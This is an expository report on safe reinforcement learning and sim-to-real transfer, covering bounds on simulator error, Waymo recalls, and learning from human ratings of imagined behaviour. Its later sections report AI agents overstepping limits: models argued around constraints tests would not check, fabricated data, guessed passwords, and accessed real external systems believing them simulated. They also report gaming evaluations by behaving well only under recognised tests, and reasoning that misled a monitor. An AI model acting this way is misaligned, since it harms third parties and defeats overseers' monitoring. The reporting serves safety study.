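Wendl and colleagues tested this on a small remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of its cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. Wendl and colleagues also prove that the limit holds with high probability if the cautious policy is safe under every version of the real dynamics that the engineers consider plausible and the robot's uncertainty estimates are sound. The limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, and they leave limits on particular states for future work.

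### What the Sim-to-Lab-to-Real guarantee assumes

Hsu and colleagues also calculate a minimum for how often the robot will succeed in places it has never seen. For this purpose they train a whole distribution of policies. At the start of each run the robot draws a random number or set of numbers that determines, for instance, whether it tends to pass obstacles on the left or the right. Let P₀ be the distribution after simulation and P the one after fine-tuning in N Lab environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

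true success rate ≥ Lab success rate − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL(P‖P₀) measures how much fine-tuning changed the distribution. The deduction grows with this change because the more the robot adapts to its particular Lab rooms, the more its results there may overstate its ability elsewhere.

The deduction also depends on the number of rooms. With δ = 0.01, the value Hsu and colleagues use, the formula would subtract about 0.20 with 100 rooms and 0.07 with 1,000, even if fine-tuning changed nothing. They use a slightly tighter version, but it still requires many rooms. In simulated rooms with dense furniture, the guaranteed success rate was 40% with 100 rooms and 62% with 1,000, while the actual rates were 58% and 70%.

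The guarantee requires that the Lab rooms are independent draws from the same distribution as the places where the robot will work. For the delivery robot, engineers could meet this requirement by picking 1,000 crossings at random from all those on its future routes, but not by picking the 1,000 nearest to the depot. The guarantee would no longer apply if the company expanded to another city or if winter came. It also covers average performance across places, so a robot could meet it while failing every time at one junction.

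The 1,000 Lab rooms in the experiment were realistic simulations, with furniture and layouts from a design dataset, so the guarantee strictly covers only further simulated rooms of the same kind. It extends to a real building only if real rooms, camera images and robot movements are distributed like the simulated ones, meaning there is no sim-to-real gap. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they tried to keep the gap small by using photorealistic rooms and fitting the simulated robot to the real one.

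Using real Lab rooms would remove this weakness but take a lot of time. Hsu and colleagues computed the guarantee by testing 1,000 sampled policies in each of the 1,000 rooms. A run lasts up to 20 seconds, so a million real runs could take more than 5,500 hours. The researchers suggest that the approach suits companies with large test facilities or fleets.

They then tested a four-legged robot in ten places in a university building, three times in each. The guaranteed rates were 70.1% for success and 70.8% for avoiding collisions. The robot succeeded in 23 of 30 runs, collided in four and failed to finish in three. All three unfinished runs were in one room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle. These results agree with the guarantee but are weak evidence for it, since a robot with a true success rate of 70% would succeed in at least 23 of 30 runs more than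 a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose places that resembled the Lab rooms. A guarantee of 70.8% allows a collision in almost three runs out of ten, which may be tolerable for a slow robot indoors but not for one in traffic.

### How much real practice remains

Recent experiments show that pretraining in a simulator can reduce real practice to minutes. As, Tirumala and colleagues pretrained three robots in a simulator, then continued training them on real hardware. One of them, an arm, could find a cube after simulation but often failed to grasp it, partly because the simulator did not reproduce how the gripper contacts the cube. After about ten minutes of real training, including resets, it grasped almost perfectly. A person still had to reset the robots and keep them safe. The researchers measured reward, so their results do not show how often someone would have to prevent an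 accident during that training.

Training on real hardware can also make a pretrained robot worse. The robot chooses actions by their estimated value, and the estimates it learned in simulation are too high for some actions on real hardware, so training favours those actions. They lead the robot into unfamiliar states, where its estimates are even less accurate, and it may forget what it learned in simulation. To prevent this, As and colleagues updated the value estimates 20 times for every policy update and kept each policy update small. When they updated both at the same rate, training failed to improve any of the three robots. Mixing in old simulated data at the start of real-world training also helped. Because performance can decline during training, a robot that drives well at first may still need close supervision.

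Remonda and colleagues used a full-size race car, which brought their experiment closer to the stakes of real traffic. They pretrained a model of the car's dynamics on simulated driving and 11 minutes of real data from set manoeuvres, such as full-throttle acceleration and driving in circles. The car then practised on an oval track in four stages of eight runs. Each stage started with all the real data collected before it.

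| Real driving data before the stage | Successful runs | Average furthest distance off the track |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | 1.53 m |
| 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 0.30 m |
| 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 0.26 m |
| 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 0.32 m |

Real driving made up only about 1% of the training data, even in the last stage. When Remonda and colleagues tried the same method without simulated data, the car drove so erratically that they had to stop the test for safety. Simulation therefore made the training possible but not harmless, since ten of the 32 runs failed. By the formula for failure-free tests, eight successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 31%.

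A conventional controller, which plans using a vehicle model written by engineers, succeeded in all its runs on the same track. Its best time was 52.47 seconds, while the learning car's was 49.55, an improvement of about 6%. That may justify the ten failures in racing, but a delivery company with a working conventional controller would have less reason to accept them.

Simulation can also reduce the number of real demonstrations a robot needs. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm had to pick up and move a chess king. With 128 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 18 of 25 trials if it had first trained on simulated ones, and in 2 of 25 if it had not. With simulated training and only 32 real demonstrations, it succeeded 7 times, which was still better than with 128 real demonstrations alone. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), simulation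 improved performance but did not reduce the hours of human work. People recorded one to two hours of demonstrations for each of five tasks whether or not the robot was pretrained, and the pretrained robot got further in every task on average.

### Whether simulation is cheap

These figures exclude the work of building the simulator. Roboticists debated that cost at a workshop of the 2020 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, summarised in *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020). Two speakers defended the statement that transferring skills from simulation is "a waste of time and money", and two opposed it. The organisers had assigned the sides, so the speakers did not necessarily believe what they argued.

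Defenders of simulation argued that it is much cheaper than building and maintaining real robots. Opponents called this a myth and pointed to the robot hand OpenAI had trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Simulation alone had cost several thousand dollars, and developing the policies to work on the real hand had taken more than a year. The defenders replied that nobody had tried to solve such a complex problem this way before, and that the cost would fall as the price of robot hardware had.

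They also disagreed about how to get variety. A simulator can generate millions of versions of a task, but the critics thought it might be cheaper to rent apartments and let robots explore them, since real homes differ in ways no programmer would think of. Everyone accepted that dangerous exploration belongs in a simulator, although the critics added that robots were becoming safer, for example through the use of soft materials. Everyone also agreed that transfer required a lot of manual tuning and that simulation alone was not enough.

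Computing has since become a minor expense for simple tasks, judging by the 15 minutes of training in *Squint*. Engineers can also share the work of building simulators. Tirumala and colleagues, for example, took their simulated arm and four-legged robot from an existing software library. A simulated street is harder to get this way, because it has to include the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians. The workshop's panel thought the simulators of the time could not handle situations involving people.

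Suppose the delivery robot would need 20,000 supervised crossings to learn from nothing, or about 167 hours, and would make a dangerous move in one crossing out of 20. After pretraining in a simulator, it would need only 2,000 crossings, or about 17 hours, and would make a dangerous move in one out of 200. If an engineer needs two months, or about 320 hours, to build and check the simulator, pretraining doubles the total human time. But the supervisor has to stop ten dangerous moves instead of 1,000, and if the supervisor misses 1% of them, the expected number of accidents falls from ten to 0.1. For a single robot, the simulator would therefore improve safety but not save labour. It would save labour only if the company reused it for other robots or cities.

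Pretraining would also make a blocker slower to train, because the agent would rarely attempt dangerous moves. If it attempted one in every 200 crossings, collecting the 600 examples from the earlier estimate would take 120,000 crossings.

### Learning on the track under an automatic supervisor

Training in the real environment from the start avoids the sim-to-real gap, but it needs a safeguard that works before the robot has learned anything. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) built one for a car a tenth the size of a Formula 1 car. Their safeguard is a supervisor program, so no person has to judge each steering command.

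To prepare, the program divides a map of the track into small squares, 40 to the metre, and the car's possible directions into 41 angles. Each pairing of a square with an angle is one state, so there are 65,600 states per square metre. The program first marks every state on the track as safe. It then removes the states from which all nine steering angles it considers would take the car out of the safe set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining states approximate the car's viability kernel.

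While the car drives, the supervisor uses a simple vehicle model to predict where the proposed steering command would take it. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the supervisor allows the command. Otherwise, a conventional controller steers the car back towards the middle of the track. The learner receives a penalty of −1 for every intervention and no other reward, so it learns to drive without needing correction.

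Starting from a random policy, the car learned to drive in two laps without crashing. This took around 800 decisions at ten per second, or 80 seconds of driving. The whole session lasted about ten minutes because the car kept stopping to update its policy. The supervisor intervened often at first and rarely towards the end, and Evans and colleagues removed it for the tests. The car then completed a lap in 32.5 seconds and steered much more smoothly than it did with a policy trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator, which took 35.5 seconds. It was also faster on a second track that neither policy had trained on.

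The gain may not have come from avoiding the sim-to-real gap. The two policies had learned from different rewards, and the simulator-trained one also drove more slowly and less smoothly when Evans and colleagues tested both in simulation, where it faced no gap. The other policy may have driven better because its reward penalized interventions. The experiment does show that a car can learn on a real track in minutes without crashing when a good enough program supervises it.

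The guard depends on a model, so someone has to map the track, describe how the car moves and check that the description is accurate enough. A model that predicts one step ahead does need less detail than a simulator for a whole training run. The car was also the only thing moving on the track, and it drove at a constant speed. On a street, the safe set would have to account for every vehicle nearby. If one van could be in any of 100 positions at any of 20 speeds, the program would have 2,000 times as many states to check, and a second van would multiply that number by 2,000 again.

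## Dangers that simulated training leaves in place

A policy that never caused an accident in a simulator can still cause one on the street. Small errors in the simulator's predictions accumulate over a long run. The simulator may leave out rare events, and real people may not behave like the simulated ones. Training can also steer the policy towards situations that the simulator gets wrong.

### How small errors accumulate

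Suppose the delivery robot brakes at the kerb. In the simulator it stops in time with probability 99% and rolls into the road with probability 1%. On the real street, the figures are 98.9% and 1.1%. The total variation distance between the real probabilities p and the simulated ones p̂ is half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states s′:

TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|.

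Here it is 0.001. It is also the most by which p and p̂ can disagree about the probability of any event.

Let ε be the largest total variation distance for any state and action. Imagine a real robot and a simulated twin that start in the same state and follow the same policy. One can pair their random outcomes so that the two robots stay together at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and they are therefore still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. In the worst case, every real robot that parts from its twin ends in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within H steps therefore satisfies

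P_real ≤ P_sim + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) limits how much real outcomes can differ from simulated ones, and the last term follows from that result. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the term is 0.63. At five decisions a second, 1,000 steps is just over three minutes of driving, so a robot that never has an accident in simulation could have a 63% chance of a real one within that time.

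| Largest error per step (ε) | One crossing (150 steps) | 1,000 steps | One hour (18,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.63 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.095 | 0.83 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.0010 | 0.018 |

A better proof cannot lower these numbers without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr give an example of two environments, each with one good state and one bad state. In the first, the good state lasts forever, while in the second, every step carries a chance ε of moving permanently to the bad state. If the first is the simulator and the second is the real environment, the real probability of catastrophe over H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how simulators are trained.

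The bound also doesn't save the planner much testing. To bring the added term below one in 10,000 crossings, ε must be below about one in 1.5 million. Even if every mismatch were easy to recognise, the 3/p rule for failure-free tests would require 4.5 million real decisions without a mismatch, or 250 hours of driving. Testing the robot directly for the same accident rate takes just as long.

### Why the real risk is usually smaller

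Most simulator errors do not lead to accidents. If the real robot drifts slightly to the left of the simulated one, it can steer back, but the bound treats the run as a failure. The bound also uses the largest error for every state and action. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator. A badly modelled railway line then does not affect the estimate if the robot never goes near it.

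Total variation also ignores the size of an error. If both the simulator and the street are fully predictable, and the simulator places the robot one millimetre too far forward, the total variation distance is 1, the same as for an error of ten metres. In developing the SPiDR method, As and colleagues instead measured how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. They multiplied this distance by a constant that reflects how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. This measure is much more useful for a robot whose danger grows gradually as it approaches the road, but engineers cannot calculate either it or total variation exactly without real data.

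Engineers can use such data to find out where the simulator is inaccurate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes a method that estimates an error limit for each state and action, with a stated confidence, and more samples can tighten the limit. A planner could then send the supervisor to the places where the errors may be largest. Real data can also reduce the errors. *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for when engineers cannot edit the simulator's code, which alters the robot's commands before they reach the simulator. If the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, a command to brake fully can be changed to 80% braking in the simulator.

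The remaining gap between simulation and reality can still make a robot unsafe. As and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, then ran the car five times and the legged robot ten times in the real world. With ordinary domain randomization, both met their safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on real hardware. The car often overshot its target. When training included the SPiDR penalty for situations where simulators disagree, both robots stayed within their limits. These trials are small, but they show that meeting a limit in a randomized simulator is poor evidence of safety on real hardware.

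### Events that the simulator lacks

Randomization varies only what engineers have thought to include. They may vary the grip of the tyres and the speed of the vans but never add a burst water main. Similarly, a simulator learned from recordings cannot include a kind of event that nobody recorded. Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the omission, because an event that is always fatal but occurs once in a million steps adds at most one millionth to the total variation distance between the simulator and the real environment.

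Waymo's errors in freeway construction zones in 2026 show that such conditions can cause failures even in a system that has driven hundreds of millions of miles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. On April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the second half of June, it updated their software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and it began returning to freeways on June 25.

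The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back the cars behind it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it starting November 11. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). A second recall for closed lanes followed, and Claims Journal reported on November 23 that Waymo was still working on the remedy (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

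None of this shows that simulated training was at fault. According to Waymo's July account, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Either problem could arise in a system trained entirely on real roads.

The case still shows how rare these failures are. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June, on all kinds of road, and its report lists 13 entries into construction zones, or one in about four million miles. All 13 happened on three days. They came in groups because every car runs much the same software, so if one car wrongly enters a closure, the next probably will too. The 13 entries therefore vary far less than 13 unrelated failures would, which makes them less useful to engineers who want to reproduce the problem in a simulator and to testers who want to estimate how often it will happen.

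Floods are another example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in April 2026. The software could make a car slow down and then drive into standing water. NHTSA listed 3,791 affected vehicles.

### People who react to the system

A simulator can replay the recorded movements of real pedestrians, but those recorded pedestrians do not react to the robot. If the simulated robot edges forward, a recorded pedestrian keeps walking, whereas a real one might stop, wave it through or step back. Engineers can give simulated pedestrians a policy for reacting to the robot, but they have to base it on how people behave around human drivers or earlier robots.

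People can also change their behaviour once they know the robot. Suppose pedestrians step in front of it in one of every 200 simulated crossings, and it fails to stop one time in 1,000 when they do. It hits someone once in 200,000 crossings. After the robot has been in use for a few months, local schoolchildren learn that it brakes for them, and people now step out in one of every 20 crossings. The robot brakes as well as before, but it now hits someone once in 20,000 crossings. Testing it before release, even on real streets, would not have revealed the higher rate.

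Police officers directing traffic are a harder case, because they expect drivers to follow signals and remember them. The other Waymo recall of November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection, where a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, Claims Journal reports. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and says the recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still holds when a bus hides the officer. To train for this, a simulator needs officers who give orders, vehicles that block the view and other drivers who act on the same orders. Again, the recall does not show what part simulation played in Waymo's training.

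### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Training searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including actions that earn it only because of a simulator error. Suppose the robot compares 100 ways of crossing a street that all take equally long in reality, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one second. On average, the way that looks fastest will look about 2.5 seconds faster than it is. With 10,000 ways, the gap rises to almost four seconds. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but a wider search is more likely to find its largest errors.

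Training in a simulator can favour behaviour that is safe only in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too well in sharp turns, a robot rewarded for speed may learn to dart into the road and swerve out of a van's path at the last moment. A robot that had never trained in this simulator would seldom try such a turn, so the error would hardly affect it. Engineers should therefore not assume that the simulator's average error, measured with an early policy, still holds for the finished one, because training may have moved the policy towards the states where the error is largest.

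Software agents can exploit their training environments in a similar way. These agents are usually language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Developers often replace the real tools with imitations during training and testing. A mock shop accepts orders without charging anyone, a mock inbox delivers no mail, and a second language model can play the customer. The agent can then make thousands of bad purchases without anyone losing money or having to approve each one.

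Simulated environments have flaws too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in training. A classifier flagged about 2% of late training episodes because the model had recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes across training, the model argued that the tests would not check whether it had complied.

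Some mock websites had faults that made the intended solution impossible. On these sites, the model sometimes fabricated data, guessed passwords or bypassed warnings, and justified this by saying that the site was only a simulation. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training. The sites were indeed fake, but this habit is dangerous if it carries over to real ones.

An experiment with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, suggests that simulated training can teach a model harmful behavior. Anthropic trained a variant of the model in environments that encouraged it to cheat for reward. In a simulated test that could only be solved by attacking an uninvolved company, this variant did so in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's released models did. Because the test was also simulated, the percentage may not carry over to real systems.

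### Agents that took real systems for simulated ones

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They worked in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours without a person directing each step. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found the fourth in August.

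The models responded differently to signs that their environment was real. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. An internal research model spent a long time testing the connection and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise.

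Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had apparently believed what the testers told them, but it changed its view after further experiments. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding events, they were much more likely to judge it real. This result alone is weak evidence of bias, because the missing context included a statement that there was no internet access, which a careful reader would have given some weight. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

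Anthropic suggests that simulated training may have contributed. Because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the company did not find a definite cause, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during training. Mythos 5 also behaved worse than the company's other models in most of the follow-up tests, so simulated training cannot fully explain the behaviour.

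Such a model can also reach real systems without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

The incidents show that an agent can form a belief about whether its environment is real and act on it. This problem hardly arises with a delivery robot, whose policy usually forms no such belief. Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models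 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

The agents that suspected a test were right, which makes the results hard to interpret. Another language model wrote the simulated people's messages, and some of the messages read that way. An agent that would be careful with real people may therefore look reckless in such a test. An agent that recognises a safety test and behaves well only while it lasts would look better than it is. Adding more runs doesn't reduce either error.

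More training on appropriate limits can reduce biased reasoning, though the evidence again comes from simulated scenarios. Anthropic gave a version of Mythos 5 more tasks that taught such limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the model easier to use without them, and now considers that a mistake.

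### What still has to be checked in the real environment

Defenders of simulation can reply that a system can safely learn from catastrophes only in a simulator. No one would let a real car hit road workers until it learned to avoid them. Engineers who discover a new failure can also rebuild it in the simulator and vary it thousands of times.

This is a good reason to train in simulation first, but simulated results aren't sufficient for release, because the system can practise only the catastrophes that the simulator contains. Simulated practice is also harmless only while the simulator is cut off from the real world, as Anthropic's incidents show. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. Testers therefore have to confirm before the run that a software agent's environment has no outside connection, and watch for one during the run, even if they have told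 the agent that it has no access.

Monitoring must not depend on the agent's account of whether its environment is real. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. An agent with access to real accounts also needs limits on what it can do without a person's approval, starting with payments, deletions and other irreversible actions.

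Supervised tests of a robot can concentrate on rare conditions by staging them. Suppose the delivery robot meets a closed pavement once in 2,000 crossings. A supervisor sets up 30 different closures in a yard, at ten minutes each, and the robot handles all of them. By the 3/p rule, its failure rate at such closures is probably below 10%, so closures should cause a failure in fewer than one crossing in 20,000. The tests take five hours. Establishing the same limit through ordinary driving would take 60,000 crossings, or 500 hours. The time saved depends on how closely the staged closures resemble real ones, and the supervisor can stage only hazards that someone has already thought of.

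The rest will appear only in normal operation, so someone has to keep monitoring the system after release. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo noticed this through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and updated its software that autumn. Fixes need the same scrutiny as the original system. By November 2026, regulators were investigating whether the update had failed, since most of the known school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

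## Collecting human feedback on imagined behaviour

Engineers who train a robot in a simulator usually write both the simulator and the reward function, so they have to know in advance what can go wrong. People can also supply this knowledge by first recording themselves exploring safely. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict what follows each action. It then serves as a simulator, and people rate the behaviour it generates. The learner can find out that collisions are bad without colliding, and nobody has to watch it while it learns.

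### How ReQueST works

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced this method as ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one attempt to cross a street. A delivery company could apply the method in five steps:

1. Operators steer the robot around by remote control, visiting many places but staying out of danger, while it records its camera images and their commands.
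2. A network called the dynamics model learns to predict the next image from the earlier images and the next command. Feeding its predictions back into it produces a video of a crossing that never took place.
3. A person rates such imagined crossings, for instance by marking each moment as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The algorithm uses it to generate more informative crossings, and the rating continues until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
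5. The robot starts work. It uses the dynamics model to predict the results of many possible plans, scores them with the reward model and carries out the beginning of the best one before planning again.

On its first real crossing, the robot therefore already has a low score for advancing in front of a van.

Reddy and colleagues took a shortcut in the first step by collecting their data through random movement, which can itself cause harm. They suggested safe demonstrations by experts as an alternative, and noted that one dynamics model can be used for any number of later tasks.

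### Choosing which trajectories to rate

Most random crossings would teach the reward model little. ReQueST therefore searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) estimates how useful a rating of τ would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the dynamics model, and λ sets the importance of realism. The algorithm uses four versions of J and generates a separate trajectory for each.

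| What J measures | Possible result for the delivery robot | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models trained on the same ratings | It stops with its front wheels over the kerb | To settle unclear cases |
| High predicted reward | It darts across between two vans | To find bad behaviour that the reward model approves |
| Low predicted reward | It drives into the path of a van | To collect examples of danger |
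| Difference from trajectories already rated | It reverses along a cycle path | To cover unfamiliar behaviour |

Searching for behaviour with high predicted reward can correct the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. In one test, an agent had to move across a square to a goal. The early ratings came from a path that led up and to the right, so the reward model predicted even more reward beyond the goal. The algorithm generated positions there, the rater marked them as neutral, and the error disappeared.

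In a car-racing video game, leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt performance the most, because the other searches produced too few examples of the car leaving the road. The algorithm also performed best in this game when its trajectories strictly followed the dynamics model, whereas in the square it had to be allowed to propose jumps that the agent could not make.

The square contained a trap in the corner opposite the agent's starting point. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on real trajectories failed 75% of the time when they started near the trap. The researchers designed this test to suit their method. They wrote the dynamics by hand and let the algorithm query any position. A program also replaced the human rater in all their experiments.

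Generating clips of dangerous moves on request reduces the estimated labelling time. By the earlier estimate, a supervisor who needs 600 examples of dangerous moves has to watch an untrained robot for 100 hours, or a trained one for 5,000. If half of the imagined clips show a dangerous move, the supervisor needs 1,200 clips. Rating them at 50 seconds each takes about 17 hours, however well the robot already behaves, but someone has to make the recordings first.

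### The apple-collecting experiment

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors in a 3D game. The agent sees an arena in first person and has about 15 seconds to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The other contains two red blocks that the agent must not touch. The distance between the blocks determines the reward the agent receives, so it can get a high reward by pushing them apart without eating any apples. Each version comes in three sizes, and the danger is closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

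Twenty contractors spent eight hours each recording their exploration, 160 hours in total. They were told to visit every part of the arena and vary their movements without falling or touching the blocks. Rating imagined behaviour took only ten hours. Contractors spent the first eight on 500 clips of random behaviour and the other two on 200 clips that the algorithm had found by searching for high or low predicted reward. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to danger.

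| Agent in the arena with edges | Falls | Apples eaten, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | More than 900 during training, even in the best case | 3 |
| ReQueST | 3 to 20 times fewer during training | About 2 |
| Random movement | In about half of the test episodes | About 1 |

The standard agent received the true reward for each apple and lost one point for each fall. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to five or ten points, the agent failed to learn the task.

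All 45 falls counted in ReQueST's training happened while contractors were making the recordings. The researchers had made little effort to prevent falls and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. That is plausible, since a fall in a game does a contractor no harm, but people steering a real robot for 160 hours will probably make some mistakes too.

In the arena with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart and hardly did the task. Only ReQueST learned to collect apples there, because its reward came from the ratings. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were in the way.

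ReQueST missed apples partly because its predicted images were blurry, and apples faded in and out of view. The reward model evaluated single images, so it could not detect that an apple had just disappeared. The researchers therefore added a bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes exploited this bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

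Two problems would make the method hard to use on a street. Planning 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the real arena, because their dynamics model was not accurate enough. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application, where each test could cause an accident.

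### What recording costs

Recording made up 94% of the human time. The roughly 10 million recorded frames amount to only about 46 hours of play, so a better-organised session might need far fewer than 160 hours. Shortening the rating would save little, although some of it was unnecessary because the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 clips.

Each task takes fewer hours of human time if several tasks share the recordings. Based on the figures from the apple experiment, one task takes 170 hours, but ten tasks in the same arena would take 260, or 26 each. A company that already steers its robots by remote control could also use recordings of ordinary deliveries. The people steering those robots would not explore as widely as contractors hired to explore, so the dynamics model would be trained on fewer unusual situations.

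Many people can record at the same time, and nobody has to react within a second to a learner's mistake. Recording works less well for tasks that few people can do safely. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of helicopter aerobatics, where ordinary exploration would not be enough and experts would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres.

With this method, the person recording makes the mistakes instead of the learner. If operators steer the delivery robot for 160 hours, or 19,200 crossings, and have a collision in one crossing out of 10,000, they can expect about two collisions. An untrained robot that makes a dangerous move in one crossing out of 20 would make 960 in the same time, and a supervisor who misses 1% of them would fail to stop almost ten.

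### Making feedback faster

Raters can be left waiting while ReQueST searches for informative clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST with real users on the racing game. Each clip took more than three minutes to generate, so the best run involved about 242 minutes of waiting and 102 minutes of labelling.

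In their own method, DROPJ, the user drives inside the learned simulator for five minutes and deliberately leaves the road from time to time. The user then compares 500 pairs of clips from these drives, which takes about 66 minutes. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for two clips, it gives the first clip a probability of

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

of being the better one. Training moves this probability towards a target. The target is 1 if only the second clip is unsafe, but 0.75 if both are safe and the user simply prefers the first. Safety therefore has more influence on the reward model than speed does. The resulting car spent less time on the grass than one trained on plain preferences, but it also slowed down in turns and earned less reward.

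These times exclude the recordings, for which Kazantzidis and colleagues played the real game 600 times. At about 30 seconds per game, that is five hours. Much less might have been enough, since the car still drove fairly well with a dynamics model trained on 25 games, though it could barely drive with one trained on ten. A street is far more varied than a racing track seen from above, so the saving may not carry over.

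*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared collecting preferences between simulated trajectories with collecting preferences between recorded ones. On benchmark tasks and a simulation of patients with sepsis, using simulated trajectories led to better results with far fewer queries.

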